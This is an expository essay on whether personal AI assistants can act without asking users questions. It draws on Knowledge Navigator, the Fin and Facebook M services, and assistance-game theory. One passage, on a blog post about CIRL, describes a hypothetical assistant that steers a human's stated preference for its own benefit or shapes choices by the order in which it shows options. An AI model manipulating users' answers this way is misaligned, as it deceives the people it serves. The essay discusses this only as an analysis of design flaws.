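# Fully autonomous personal assistants and the need to ask users what they want

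## The promise of an assistant that never asks, and the argument against it

A personal assistant is software or a service that carries out everyday tasks for one person, such as booking, buying, scheduling and answering mail. Companies have promised such assistants since the 1980s, and the most appealing version does the right thing without instructions or questions. It would be *proactive*, meaning that it starts work or contacts the user without being asked, and it would have *full autonomy*, meaning that it completes a task correctly without asking the user questions or requesting approval. Critics argue that even a very capable assistant cannot work this way reliably, because tasks depend on some things that only the user knows and others that the user has not yet decided.

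### The promise since 1987

Histories of the idea tend to begin with Knowledge Navigator, a film just over five minutes long that Apple first showed in October 1987 at Educom, a conference on computing in higher education. In the film, a professor talks to an animated assistant in a bow tie on the screen of a tablet computer. Willison (2024), in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, gives the assistant's name as Phil. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence inches closer to Apple's 1987 Knowledge Navigator* describes the assistant reading out messages and the day's schedule, finding an article whose title the professor has forgotten, and handling calls. At the end, the professor leaves for lunch and tells the assistant to find out whether a meeting with Tom is possible the next morning.

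In these scenes, the professor gives one instruction after another, and confirms that the article is the right one before asking about its contents. The idea of an assistant that needs none of this appears more clearly in a speech that Apple's chairman, John Sculley, gave at about the time of the film. In the printed text, *The Relationship Between Business and Higher Education* (1989), he looked forward to "intelligent agents that can learn a user's preferences". A box printed beside the speech describes future agents that also anticipate those preferences. Users have come to imagine something similar. In *Imagining Future Digital Assistants at Work* (2022), a study of how people manage their tasks, participants described an assistant that did not necessarily need any input and worked out its instructions from context.

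Apple's team had about six weeks and $60,000 to make the film, according to Dubberly Design Office (2007), the firm of its creative director, Hugh Dubberly. The talking assistant was largely a storytelling device, since without it the professor would have sat in silence, pointing at a screen. Bud Colligan, who ran Apple's higher-education marketing and paid for the film, wrote in Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about* that it "had nothing to do with our product strategy". The press still took it for Apple's new vision after a second showing at the Macworld trade fair in January 1988. *Making Knowledge Navigator* (Dubberly, 2024) lists the vision films that followed from other companies, including Sun, AT&T, Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft. When Apple launched its voice assistant Siri, Fortune (2011) recalled researchers' complaints that the film had raised expectations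 computer science might never meet. Alan Kay, a computer scientist then at Apple, thought the main question was "is this the way we want to use technology?" rather than whether the technology was probable.

The products that followed were disappointing. In *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?* (1 September 2026), the technology columnist M.G. Siegler traces the line from Knowledge Navigator through Microsoft Bob, a cartoon house that stood in for the computer's desktop, and Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office, to Microsoft's later assistants Cortana and Copilot. Each time, the day when technology would do our tedious tasks seemed to be coming, but Siegler writes, "Sadly, that day never comes."

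Both users and companies have kept wanting such an assistant despite the failures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Knowledge Navigator* (2025) is a commentary by someone who saw the film in the early 2000s, wanted that tool more than any other, and found nothing that lived up to it for nearly a quarter of a century. Scott Jenson, a designer who had just left Google, wrote in a 2024 account reproduced by Willison that companies want an assistant that ties users to their products so tightly that nobody leaves. He called this vision "pure catnip" and said companies fear that a rival will get there first.

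By the autumn of 2026, several companies were competing over AI assistants. *The AI Assistant Wars* (Siegler, 2026) compared Meta's Muse, which was still the top app in Apple's App Store a month after its launch, with OpenAI's Dots, Apple's Siri AI, Microsoft's Copilot, the start-ups Instinct and Town, and Google's Gemini Spark, then in beta. Siegler also wondered where Anthropic was. Six days later, Anthropic released Claude Duet. According to *AI助理争夺战* (轻斟浅醉Violet, 2026), Duet reminds users of things unprompted and keeps working on tasks in the background.

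### One dinner, many tables

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Book dinner for four on Friday." The request specifies the day and the number of people, but not the restaurant, time, price, noise level or distance from home. The user's *preference* is what they would choose among these options, including the tradeoffs they would make, such as a longer drive for better food.

The request is also *underspecified*, meaning that several outcomes would satisfy it as worded but the user would not accept them all. A steakhouse across town at half past nine would count as dinner for four on Friday, but it is no use to a host who has a vegetarian guest and a babysitter who leaves at ten. A request that leaves a detail open is not underspecified if the user would accept any version of that detail. For example, someone who asks for a taxi to the station doesn't specify the colour of the car and will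 take any colour.

An assistant can work out what a user wants in two ways. *Inference* means estimating the preference from behaviour, records or knowledge of people in general, without asking. For someone hosting a dinner, past bookings may show that they like Italian food and eat at eight, and most people avoid a long drive on a weeknight. *Elicitation* means finding out by interacting with the person, through questions or in other ways. For example, the assistant might show the host three restaurants and see which one they pick, or send them a draft invitation and see what they change.

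A *clarifying question* asks what the user wants so that the assistant can choose between actions, as in "Does anyone avoid meat?" An *approval request*, such as "I have picked the steakhouse at half past nine, shall I book it?", only asks permission for a choice the assistant has already made. The host may spot the problem at that point, or may be in a meeting and tap yes. Many personal agents already have rules for permission. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) explains that they run on a file of standing instructions that covers, among other things, what the agent will not do without asking first. Such a file can stop an agent from spending money without approval, but it will not contain the diet of a guest the host invited this morning.

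### The argument, step by step

The case against the assistant that never asks has four premises, numbered 1 to 4 here, and a conclusion, numbered 5:

1. Everyday requests leave choices open.
2. Some of the missing facts are in no record that the assistant can read.
3. Some preferences do not exist until the person sees the options.
4. Acting on a wrong guess can be costly or irreversible.
5. So some interaction is needed for some tasks.

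Even careful users leave choices open, because people delegate to save effort, and a host who wrote out every condition on the dinner would already have done much of the work. Shopping requests leave choices open too. The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) begins with a user who tells an assistant to find the best deal on a new phone and buy it. The request is perfectly clear to the user, but "best" might mean the lowest price, the lowest price from a shop that takes returns, or a slightly higher price with delivery tomorrow.

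Some of the missing facts were never written down, so an assistant would lack them even with access to every message the host ever sent. For example, the host may want a quiet room in order to make peace with a brother after a quarrel, and have told nobody. Other facts are written down where the assistant can't reach them, on a partner's phone or in an account the user has chosen not to connect.

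The argument also claims that some preferences do not yet exist. The host may not have decided what a table by the river is worth until two restaurants appear side by side, one with the view and one at half the price. Psychologists and economists call this a *constructed preference*, one that a person forms while considering the options. Even reading the user's mind beforehand would not reveal a preference of this kind. Other preferences are already settled, such as that of someone who has sat at the same corner table every Friday for years.

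An assistant can guess what its user wants and leave the user to correct any mistakes when those mistakes are easy to see and undo. The Straits Times contrasts a chatbot's poor recommendation, which a person can ignore, with an assistant that spends money, sends an email, cancels a booking or discloses something private before its user notices. A sent email can't be taken back, but a mistaken restaurant booking is relatively harmless because the host can usually cancel it.

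The argument so far has a gap. Each premise is about *some* requests, facts or errors, and nothing guarantees that these occur in the same task. If the assistant lacked information only where mistakes were trivial, all four premises could be true and no task would need a question. The argument works only if missing information and serious mistakes coincide often enough to matter, and if users can answer the question or recognise the right option when they see it. Both conditions have to be tested against evidence.

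### Missing ability and missing information

Siegler attributes the long run of failures to technology that "simply isn't good enough" for an assistant to work beyond a demonstration or two. The Computer History Museum gives the example of an assistant that finds a highly rated restaurant but does not check the travel time with a mapping service, so the dinner suffers. This is a case of *missing ability*, because the travel time was available and a better assistant would have looked it up.

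The vegetarian guest is a case of *missing information* if nobody has mentioned the guest's diet anywhere the assistant can look. Better software would not help. A rough way to distinguish missing information from the limits of the software is to imagine giving the job to a competent stranger with the same records and unlimited time. If the stranger would still have to ask, the assistant lacks information.

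As assistants improve, they will find in users' records some of the information that seems to be missing today. For example, a stronger assistant might rule out a late table after reading a calendar entry about when the babysitter leaves, which a weaker one would overlook. But even a perfect reader of the records can't infer a preference that they don't reveal. Suppose a hundred hosts send the same message and have records that are identical in every way relevant to dinner, but sixty want a quiet restaurant and forty want a lively one. An assistant with only the records and the message can't tell the hosts apart, so its best policy is to book a quiet place for everyone, which will be right sixty times. A more intelligent assistant might estimate the proportion more accurately, but it could not get more than sixty right except by luck. Asking each host one question could bring it close to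 a hundred, if the hosts know what they want.

In general, when an assistant infers what people want from their records, its accuracy among people whose records look the same can be no higher than the share who hold the most common preference. Richer records raise this limit, as do habits that most people share. Greater intelligence helps an assistant reach the limit but does not raise it.

Siegler doubts that people will ever hand over travel completely, because booking is "a minefield of options and edge cases". Edge cases are a problem of ability, which better models should handle. Choosing among options also depends on what the traveller wants, and a traveller who has not said whether saving eighty dollars is worth an early flight poses the same problem to a brilliant assistant as to a poor one. In *Apple's Knowledge Navigator*, Newendorp, Sanaei and colleagues (2024) analysed the film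 to find out why its assistant still did not exist, and named privacy, social and situational factors, trust and the business case alongside the technological barriers. Privacy also limits what an assistant can infer, since it has less to work from each time a user keeps an account closed to it.

### Reasons to act first

Most requests are easier than this dinner because they have a good default, an outcome that nearly everyone who sends such a request would accept. If ninety-eight hosts in a hundred would be happy with the usual Italian place at eight, an assistant that asks every host wastes the time of those ninety-eight to spare the other two a phone call. Many open choices, like the colour of the taxi, don't matter to the user. Critics who treat every unstated detail as a reason to ask overlook that a request is underspecified only if the missing detail matters to the user.

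Questions also take up the user's attention, which the user was trying to save. A host who has to answer five questions about one dinner might as well call the restaurant. Questions can come at bad moments, and an assistant that is still waiting for an answer at six o'clock on Friday may lose the table.

Siegler adds a point in favour of proactive assistants that critics should take seriously. A person who opens an assistant that can do almost anything may not know what to request, and an assistant that acts first removes that difficulty. The critics' own premise that people form preferences by looking at options also supports acting first. A provisional booking gives the host something to react to, and may bring out the preference faster than an abstract question about atmosphere. This works only where the booking is easy to cancel, and getting the host's reaction is still a way of eliciting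 the preference, although the user experiences the assistant as having got on with the job.

The assistant's records also grow over time. Miessler (2026), in *We're All Building a Single Digital Assistant*, expects the whole field to converge on one assistant with full context about its user's life. When the user answers a question, the assistant can keep the answer as a *stored preference* and apply it to later tasks, so it has to ask about a regular guest's diet only once. On this view, the assistant needs to ask questions only in the first few months. That seems right for stable facts about familiar tasks, but it is less persuasive for the week-old quarrel with the brother or a choice that the host has never faced. The records also grow only if people let them, which is why Siegler thinks Muse's success depends partly on whether users get over their fears about privacy.

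### A strong claim and a weak one

An assistant can set an alarm for seven o'clock without asking the user anything further, so the claim that no assistant can ever be fully autonomous is false if it applies to every single task. The claim worth discussing is that no assistant, however capable, can be fully autonomous across everything one person asks of it. This is true only if there will always be facts the assistant lacks and preferences the user hasn't formed, and if these gaps keep appearing in tasks where mistakes are harmful.

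The weak claim is that an assistant earns autonomy task by task. It may book the Friday table without asking once it has good evidence of what the host wants and a mistake would do little harm, but it still asks about the wedding. Siegler's forecast of "baby steps, not one big handover" is similar, but is based more on the quality of the technology and on people getting used to it.

The strong claim would be false if records and inference became good enough that asking questions no longer improved the result of any task. The weak claim would be false if questions seldom improved results even now, or if an assistant that had proved reliable with dinners could safely handle everything else on its own. The nine cases that follow test both claims. The first is a service that put human workers behind the assistant, so weak software cannot fully explain why it asked questions.

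## Fin, an assistant service staffed by people

Sam Lessin, a former vice-president of product at Facebook, and Andrew Kortina, a co-founder of the payment app Venmo, started Fin in 2015. Customers sent it their chores by text, email or phone, as if to a single assistant, and a team of people did the work. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Andrew Kortina of Venmo and Fin on Technological Determinism* (2018), Kortina reasoned that if Google couldn't build a full-time assistant from software alone, nobody yet could. Fin would therefore put people behind the software and give them good tools, an approach the founders called "artificial artificial intelligence".

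Fin's founders still wanted an assistant that never asks users what they want. Lessin's essay *The Lessons of Fin for This Generation of 'AI Assistants'*, written after large language models arrived, quotes the company's May 2015 charter. In the charter, the founders looked forward to an agent "that knows everything about us" and wrote that "The final interface is no interface."

Fin's workers, with a customer's records in front of them, were close to the competent stranger in the test for missing information. They understood ordinary requests, knew why people send flowers and could telephone a shop. They weren't a perfect match, because they differed a lot in skill and experience, according to Kortina. A new recruit may have asked about things that a veteran would have worked out.

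### "Get kara flowers"

Lessin gives "get kara flowers" as an example of a request that only sounds simple, and he lists the questions that come up when someone tries to carry it out. He doesn't sort these questions, but they differ in where a worker could find the answers.

| Question | Likeliest source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Who is Kara? | A record: the customer's contacts or messages |
| Where does she live? | A record: the address book or an earlier order |
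| Does the customer have a favourite florist in her area? | A record of past orders, or failing that a default: a florist with a good reputation |
| Which colours do the customer and Kara like? | A default: a mixed bouquet |
| Is Kara allergic to anything? | A record if anyone has mentioned it, otherwise a default: flowers that shed little pollen |
| How much does the customer want to spend on Kara this time? | The customer |
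| How urgent is it? | The customer, unless a birthday in the calendar explains the request |
| Would the customer give up the favourite florist or flowers for faster or more reliable delivery? | The customer |

The customer may not know whether Kara has an allergy, and asking her would spoil the surprise. A worker can instead choose flowers that are safe even if she has one, with almost no downside. Colour hardly matters, since most people who send flowers would accept any decent bouquet.

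The budget is harder to work out from records, because Lessin asks what the customer wants to spend on Kara "in context", and that context may not be recorded anywhere. A customer who spent forty dollars on last year's birthday might want to spend a different amount on an apology, and the quarrel behind the apology may have happened over dinner, with no record of it. The customer may also never have had to choose between the favourite florist on Thursday and an unknown one today. Some customers would answer at once and others would have to think. Lessin's list is therefore good evidence that requests leave choices open and that records have gaps, but only weak evidence that some preferences don't exist until the person sees the options.

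A worker wouldn't have to send the customer eight messages to answer the eight questions. Asking only what the flowers were for would tell the worker roughly how much to spend and how soon they had to arrive. The worker could probably guess the trade-off as well, since birthday flowers from the second-best florist are better than ones that arrive two days late.

### Collecting preferences and using them again

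In Lessin's view, an assistant service has to start by collecting many preferences and then guess which ones apply to each request. Fin collected them while doing tasks. When a customer named a florist for one order, the worker could save the name, and Fin's software would show it to whoever handled a later order. Kortina gave the example of making a dentist appointment. People do this so rarely that a customer whose assistant leaves every year has to explain the details again each time, but Fin kept them when a worker left.

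Fin's workers also pooled what they learned about the world, such as how to book tickets for the musical *Hamilton*. This shared index of good services, which could cover anything from sushi in Palo Alto to jet-ski rental in Key West, was Lessin's favourite part of the project. This knowledge improves the defaults, so a worker who already knows a reliable florist in Kara's town has less reason to ask the customer for one.

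Lessin writes that recalling the right preference at the right moment "isn't easy". A stored preference shows what someone wanted in one situation, and a worker who applies it to another is inferring that it still holds. A customer who chose the cheapest bouquet for a colleague may not want the cheapest for Kara. Modern memory systems face the same difficulty, although Lessin thinks language models would be better than Fin was at collecting preferences and understanding the context of a request.

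Several reviewers on Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new products, praised Fin for remembering them. One reviewer complained that Fin got to know its customers through their requests "as opposed to asking upfront your preferences". Another wrote that Fin took some time to learn but became "amazing and efficient" within a week for customers who set up their preferences correctly. These few volunteered opinions can't show what most customers thought.

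Fin's retention of customer information reduced customers' privacy. When Fin launched a version for the workplace chat service Slack in October 2018, a commenter on Product Hunt (2018) quoted its data policy. Under that policy, Fin kept everything it learned from customers, including from their calendars, address books and email accounts, and as a general rule shared it with other people without naming the source. Customers who wanted to be able to delete something had to put it in a separate "Vault".

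Fin also wrote scripts, which Lessin calls recipes, for common tasks such as scheduling a meeting or booking a flight. A recipe listed the steps, the critical preferences to collect if they were missing, when to check in with the customer, and how to handle problems or delays. When to ask a question was therefore based on experience with similar tasks and depended less on the judgment of the worker doing the job. This spared customers from new workers who asked about everything or nothing. But a fixed check, such as confirming the budget on every order, wastes the time of a customer who never cares about the budget, unless the worker can see a stored preference that makes the check unnecessary.

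### Requests without questions

Lessin's essay also contains strong evidence for an assistant that acts without asking questions. Customers would say "buy me X" into a microphone and it would arrive at their door: "No interface needed, no bullshit, no questions even!" They liked recurring tasks even more, such as sending their mother flowers once a month, which they only had to request once. Lessin is a founder remembering a product he loved, and he doesn't say what share of tasks went this smoothly, but reviewers also praised the recurring tasks.

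A customer who asks Fin to buy X has already given the most important information. Once Fin had the customer's address and a way to pay, the worker mostly had to choose a seller and perhaps a brand, and the customer could often return a wrong purchase. It also helped that the customers were rich. Lessin describes them as mostly a few thousand people in the tech world with "more money than time", and a commenter on Product Hunt, quoting Fin's pricing page, wrote that most users spent between $500 and $5,000 a month. People like that seldom mind paying ten dollars too much for a phone charger. If the customer had been on a tighter budget, the worker might well have needed to ask about price.

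For recurring tasks, Fin reused decisions the customer had already made. To set up the mother's flowers, the customer had to say who should get them and how often, which is elicitation. Fin then relied on the stored answers for each later delivery. Those deliveries were fully autonomous, which fits the weak claim about autonomy. This works only while the facts stay the same. If the mother goes into hospital, the flowers will still go to her home.

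Fin could handle unusual preferences if they were stable. One reviewer, a self-described "terrible edge case customer", worked across several time zones, met people in person only from Sunday to Thursday and took calls only from Monday to Wednesday. After about a year of heavy use, the reviewer found it hard to imagine being without Fin. A worker with these rules on file could follow them without asking, while an assistant that relied on what people generally want would have made scheduling mistakes every week.

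Fin was less good at working out which chores a person had. Kortina said that the company couldn't know "a priori what your needs are", and that it helped to talk to customers and ask them. He was answering a question about marketing, but a proactive assistant has the same problem, because it has to find out that a chore exists before it can take it over unprompted.

Customers also had a financial reason to dislike questions, because Fin charged by the minute. One reviewer on Product Hunt found the bills fair as long as customers gave all the details at the start, "without too much back and forth". Another was furious at having to ask for tracking information and then pay for the time it took to provide it.

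### Why Lessin thinks such services fail

Fin had trouble growing while keeping both its profit margins and its quality, Lessin writes, and the founders eventually closed the assistant service. An entry on the venture firm Accel's job board, *Fin Assistant. (2015 - 2019)*, dates the closure to 2019. The company turned to software that measures how customer-service staff work. Lessin explained in *Interview with Sam Lessin, Co-founder & Co-CEO of Fin* (2021) that the software grew out of Fin's own difficulty in seeing what its workers were doing. He tells most people who now want to start an assistant service that it will fail.

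Lessin's main reason is liability, by which he means refunds and angry customers more than lawsuits. An assistant depends on many businesses it doesn't control, and the customer blames the assistant when something goes wrong. Frequent users will notice even a tiny error rate. Someone who delegates ten tasks a week to a service that gets 99 in 100 right will still see about five mistakes a year. The service could protect itself by doing very little, but then it would be useless.

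The mistakes are also expensive. A cold takeaway costs a delivery company the price of a meal, but an assistant is most useful for booking flights, hotels and important business dinners, where mistakes cost more. A company that earned a commission of 10% or 20% on everything it booked might be able to compensate people when these bookings went wrong, but according to Lessin, one that only charges for its time can't.

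Customers also tend to believe they would have done the job better or faster themselves. Lessin found this "hilarious" because they were so often wrong. One largely satisfied reviewer admitted thinking this whenever a bill came as a surprise, and an angry one insisted that nobody needs fifteen minutes to make a reservation.

Facebook ran a similar experiment over roughly the same period. In August 2015 it announced M, an assistant inside its Messenger app. *Facebook, Google, and the battle for mobile intent* (Griffith, 2015) described M as a mixture of artificial intelligence and human "trainers" whom Facebook employed. M was originally meant to do everything from haggling over utility bills to buying tickets "with minimal input", according to Social Media Today, and contractors oversaw every request. Only about 2,000 people in California ever had access, Quartz reported. *Facebook gives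 its 007s license to kill M* (The Register, 2018) attributes the failure to M's reliance on people to handle requests it couldn't understand, which meant it could never have grown. Facebook closed the service on 19 January 2018. It told CNNMoney that it had wanted to find out what people "needed and expected of an assistant" and had learned a lot, but gave no details (*Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant*, 2018). M therefore confirms that human labour makes an assistant hard to expand, but adds little about when an assistant has to ask.

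### Whether liability and preferences are separate problems

Lessin blames Fin's failure on liability, and Kortina told Y Combinator that the hardest thing about Fin was the complexity of accepting any task. Neither founder blames the failure on not knowing what customers wanted. If they are right, an assistant could know its customers perfectly and still fail as a business.

Two of Lessin's examples show that each problem can occur without the other. In one, the man delivering a bouncy castle gets a flat tyre, and the customer decides that they would have known not to trust him. Asking the customer what they wanted would not have saved the party. In the other, a rafting trip goes exactly as planned, but the customer finds it dull. Asking whether they wanted rapids or scenery might have helped. An assistant that could afford to refund every disappointed customer still couldn't give them the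 afternoon back.

They overlap wherever the assistant makes a choice. Lessin observes that a service is valuable because it chooses for its customers, but the more it chooses, the more blame it takes on. A clarifying question can improve the choice and also makes the customer partly responsible for it. An approval request may make the customer partly responsible without improving the choice. A customer who taps yes to the rafting trip has less reason to complain afterwards, even if the trip was a poor guess. A company that is afraid of refunds therefore has a motive to keep requesting approval when it already knows what the customer wants, so how often a product interrupts its users is a poor measure of how much information it lacks.

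Lessin's comparison with human assistants also connects the two problems. Human assistants make mistakes all the time, he writes, and sometimes choose services that let their employers down. Their employers keep them because they know so much context that replacing them would be slow and expensive. Much of that context is knowledge of what the employer wants. Lessin expects customers of digital assistants to leave after a few mistakes, because they will be able to take their preferences to a rival. He also wrote that a world in which everyone has a personal assistant was "miles and miles away". The technology has moved faster than that suggests. In an episode excerpted in *Sam Lessin on Startups & Entrepreneurship*, he mentions that what he calls "my bot" now writes topic lists for his podcast. But a list of topics is easier to check and correct than a flight booked to the wrong city.

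## The assistance game, a formal model of a helper who does not know the goal

Fin's workers learned from experience which questions to ask. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper by four computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, treats the same problem mathematically. It describes a game between a person who knows what they want and a helper who does not, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. The game has no refunds, hourly bills or inexperienced staff, so if an ideal helper still asks questions, the reason must be missing information.

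### The rules

Two players, a human and an assistant, act in a shared world. The formal definition has these parts:

- a set of states *s*, each describing the world at one moment
- a set of actions *h* for the human and a set of actions *a* for the assistant
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward *R*(*s*, *h*, *a*; *θ*), a number for how good a step is for the human, where the parameter *θ* stands for the human's preferences
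- a probability distribution over the starting state and *θ*, and a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

For a travel assistant, the state would include the available fares and the traveller's calendar. The assistant could search, book or ask a question, and the traveller could answer or reject a suggestion. The parameter *θ* might be the number of dollars the traveller would pay to avoid leaving at dawn.

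The human sees *θ* at the start and the assistant doesn't, although both know how likely each value is. At every step, each sees the state, acts, and sees what the other did. Both try to maximise the same total, the expected sum of *γᵗR* over all steps *t*. The assistant therefore has no aims of its own and does well only if the human gets what they want.

Since the assistant can't see *θ*, it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible value of *θ*. After each human action, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each *θ* by the probability that a person with those preferences would act that way, then rescales the results to add up to one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players can do as well as possible when the assistant's choices depend only on the current state and this belief, and the human's depend only on those and *θ*, so the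 assistant doesn't need to remember anything else about the past.

### A question as a move in the game

Asking a question is one of the assistant's possible actions, like booking a seat. Asking earns no bonus and doesn't itself advance the trip, but the answer can improve the assistant's belief about what the user wants and so lead to a better booking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, although the rules include neither aim.

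Suppose a traveller's records show forty flights, each the cheapest available. The traveller's employer would pay only for the cheapest flight. Now the traveller is paying for a private trip and asks the assistant to book it. The cheapest flight costs $180 and leaves at six in the morning. Another costs $260 and leaves at ten.

Two reward functions fit the records equally well. The traveller may care mostly about money and be willing to pay only $20 to avoid the early start. Or the traveller may hate early starts and be willing to pay $200, but have had no chance to do so on the employer's budget. Either person would have taken the same forty flights, so under Bayes' rule the records do not change the assistant's belief about which is right, and records of another four hundred business trips would not change it either.

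The table gives the traveller's loss from each booking, compared with the flight that suits them better.

| | Six o'clock flight, $180 | Ten o'clock flight, $260 |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay $20 to avoid the early start | $0 | $60 |
| Would pay $200 to avoid the early start | $120 | $0 |

If the assistant thinks the two preferences equally likely, the six o'clock flight has an expected loss of $60 and the ten o'clock flight an expected loss of $30, so its best guess is the later flight. But it could first ask, "Would you pay $80 more to leave at ten instead of six?" An honest answer would reduce the expected loss from $30 to zero. That $30 improvement is the question's *value of information*, meaning how much better the expected outcome becomes if the assistant learns the answer before it acts. An assistant that plays the game well will ask the question when answering it would bother the traveller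 less than losing $30.

The same calculation works for any choice. If *U*(*a*, *θ*) is how good action *a* is for a person with preferences *θ*, and E is the average over the assistant's belief, then a question that reveals *θ* is worth

E[maxₐ *U*(*a*, *θ*)] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *θ*)].

On the left, the assistant can choose the best action for each *θ*, while on the right it has to choose one action for all of them. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when one action is best whatever the person's preferences are. If the ten o'clock flight were also the cheapest, both kinds of traveller would want it and the assistant should book it without asking. The value of asking also falls as the assistant becomes more confident. If it were 95% sure that the traveller cared mostly about money, the question would be worth only $6.

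A question on the right subject is still useless if both kinds of traveller would give the same answer. Asking who paid for the earlier trips, for example, would explain the records but wouldn't show which kind of traveller the user is. An approval request such as "I've found the cheapest flight, shall I book it?" is little better if the traveller doesn't know that a later flight exists.

A small sacrifice by the human can also be worthwhile if it teaches the robot what the human wants. In an example from the same paper, a human and a robot make staples and paperclips. The human makes two items first, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Two staples would be the most valuable first step on their own, at 1.02, but the robot would take them as a sign that the human wanted staples and make 90, worth 45.9.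 If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains about 4 on the robot's.

The traveller's forty bookings contain no such hints, because nobody chose those flights to teach an assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared doing with teaching in a computer simulation, where a robot had to learn which parts of a map were valuable by watching someone move around it. An "expert" went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a "teacher" also visited the second-best area. With 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better on every measure after watching the teacher. However, the experts and teachers were programs, and users who delegate to save effort may not make the extra effort to teach.

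### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out someone's reward function from what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because a person who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell favoured reward functions under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

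More varied evidence can remove much of this ambiguity. The assistant might have learned what it needed to know from a single earlier trip that the traveller paid for personally and that involved a similar choice between price and sleep.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse problem that arises because people are not perfectly rational. It divides a person into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both *R* and *p* from it. This is like trying to work out two numbers when you know only that they add up to ten.

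For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. The forty bookings fit a sensible traveller who likes to save money, but they also fit one who wants nothing and buys the cheapest ticket by reflex, or one who wants to waste money and consistently fails. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

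When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe the planner and the reward together. The absurd explanations are short by this measure. The reflex takes little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing the signs of a sensible planner and reward produces the hopeless spendthrift and adds almost nothing to the length. A sensible explanation is probably longer than the reflex because it has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and support this with informal arguments. Their results also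 depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

### What language models change

People easily dismiss the hopeless spendthrift. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as a sensible way to pursue it. These assumptions go beyond a preference for simplicity and can't come from observing behaviour.

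Language models have learned a lot of this kind of knowledge from training text, which is full of people explaining, excusing and criticising one another's choices. A current model can easily suggest that a company travel policy explains forty cheap flights. The theorems apply to an observer with no prior knowledge of people, so they don't prove that a language model has to ask this traveller, or anyone else, a question.

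*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a blog post about assistance games, argues that an AI needs "bridging assumptions" to infer preferences from behaviour, and that machine learning can't provide the key ones. This seems too strict for everyday errands. A model that imitates ordinary human judgment will misread people in the ways that people misread each other, but Fin's workers also had only ordinary human judgment to rely on.

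General knowledge of people still doesn't settle which flight to book, because both kinds of traveller are normal. As with the hundred dinner hosts, a model might accurately estimate how common each preference is without being able to tell which one this traveller has. The case for asking therefore depends on everyday uncertainty between two common preferences and doesn't need the strange travellers in the theorems. A single message complaining about dawn flights could make the question unnecessary.

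Answers are a form of behaviour, and the assistant has to interpret them like any other. A traveller who agrees to pay $80 more may want the later flight, may wish to seem easygoing, or may have misread the price. If Armstrong and Mindermann's results made it impossible to learn from bookings, they would also make it impossible to learn from answers, so they can't show that asking works where watching fails.

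Questions have the more modest advantage that they can distinguish between two travellers who have behaved identically for years, if people mostly answer simple questions truthfully. Other kinds of elicitation can do the same, and letting the traveller pick between the two flights may be more reliable than asking about an abstract trade-off. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change what people report about their own values. The basic game also assumes that the human knows *θ* from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) instead models a human who has to learn it by trying things.

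A badly designed assistant may have a reason to influence the answer. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, another blog post, describes a hypothetical robot that uses less energy if the human chooses home delivery. If its designers define the human's preference as whatever the human says when asked, the robot does best by getting the human to say "home delivery". The standard game avoids this because *θ* is fixed before the assistant acts, so pressure on the human could distort the answer but not change the preference. A constructed preference, however, could change under the assistant's influence. A traveller who decides what a lie-in is worth only after seeing the fares may decide differently if the assistant shows a $400 flight first.

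### Waiting until a question matters

Many systems first learn what a person wants and then act on it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this approach with assistance games, in which an assistant can ask questions while it works. In one example, a kitchen robot fetches an apple that may have worms in it. The robot doesn't know whether the human would want a wormy apple in the rubbish or on the compost heap, and it asks only if it finds worms.

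This follows from the formula for the value of a question. Until the robot finds worms, it would do the same thing whatever the human thinks of compost, so it can wait to ask and may never need to. Likewise, a travel assistant has no reason to ask whether the user minds early starts until it finds a cheaper early flight. If Fin had asked about preferences upfront, as its reviewer wanted, the reviewer would have had to answer many questions that never became relevant.

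Waiting works well in the game because the human is there at every step. A real traveller may be asleep when the cheap fare is about to expire, so an assistant that expects its user to be out of reach should ask sooner, even if the question seems unnecessary at the time.

A robot can detect some gaps before they cause trouble. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu observe that people who demonstrate a task to a robot may neglect parts of it, because they have too much to think about or because a movement is physically hard. They propose a method for detecting which parts the demonstrations left unclear, so that the robot can ask for explanations of them.

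### Building houses with an assistant that cannot see the plan

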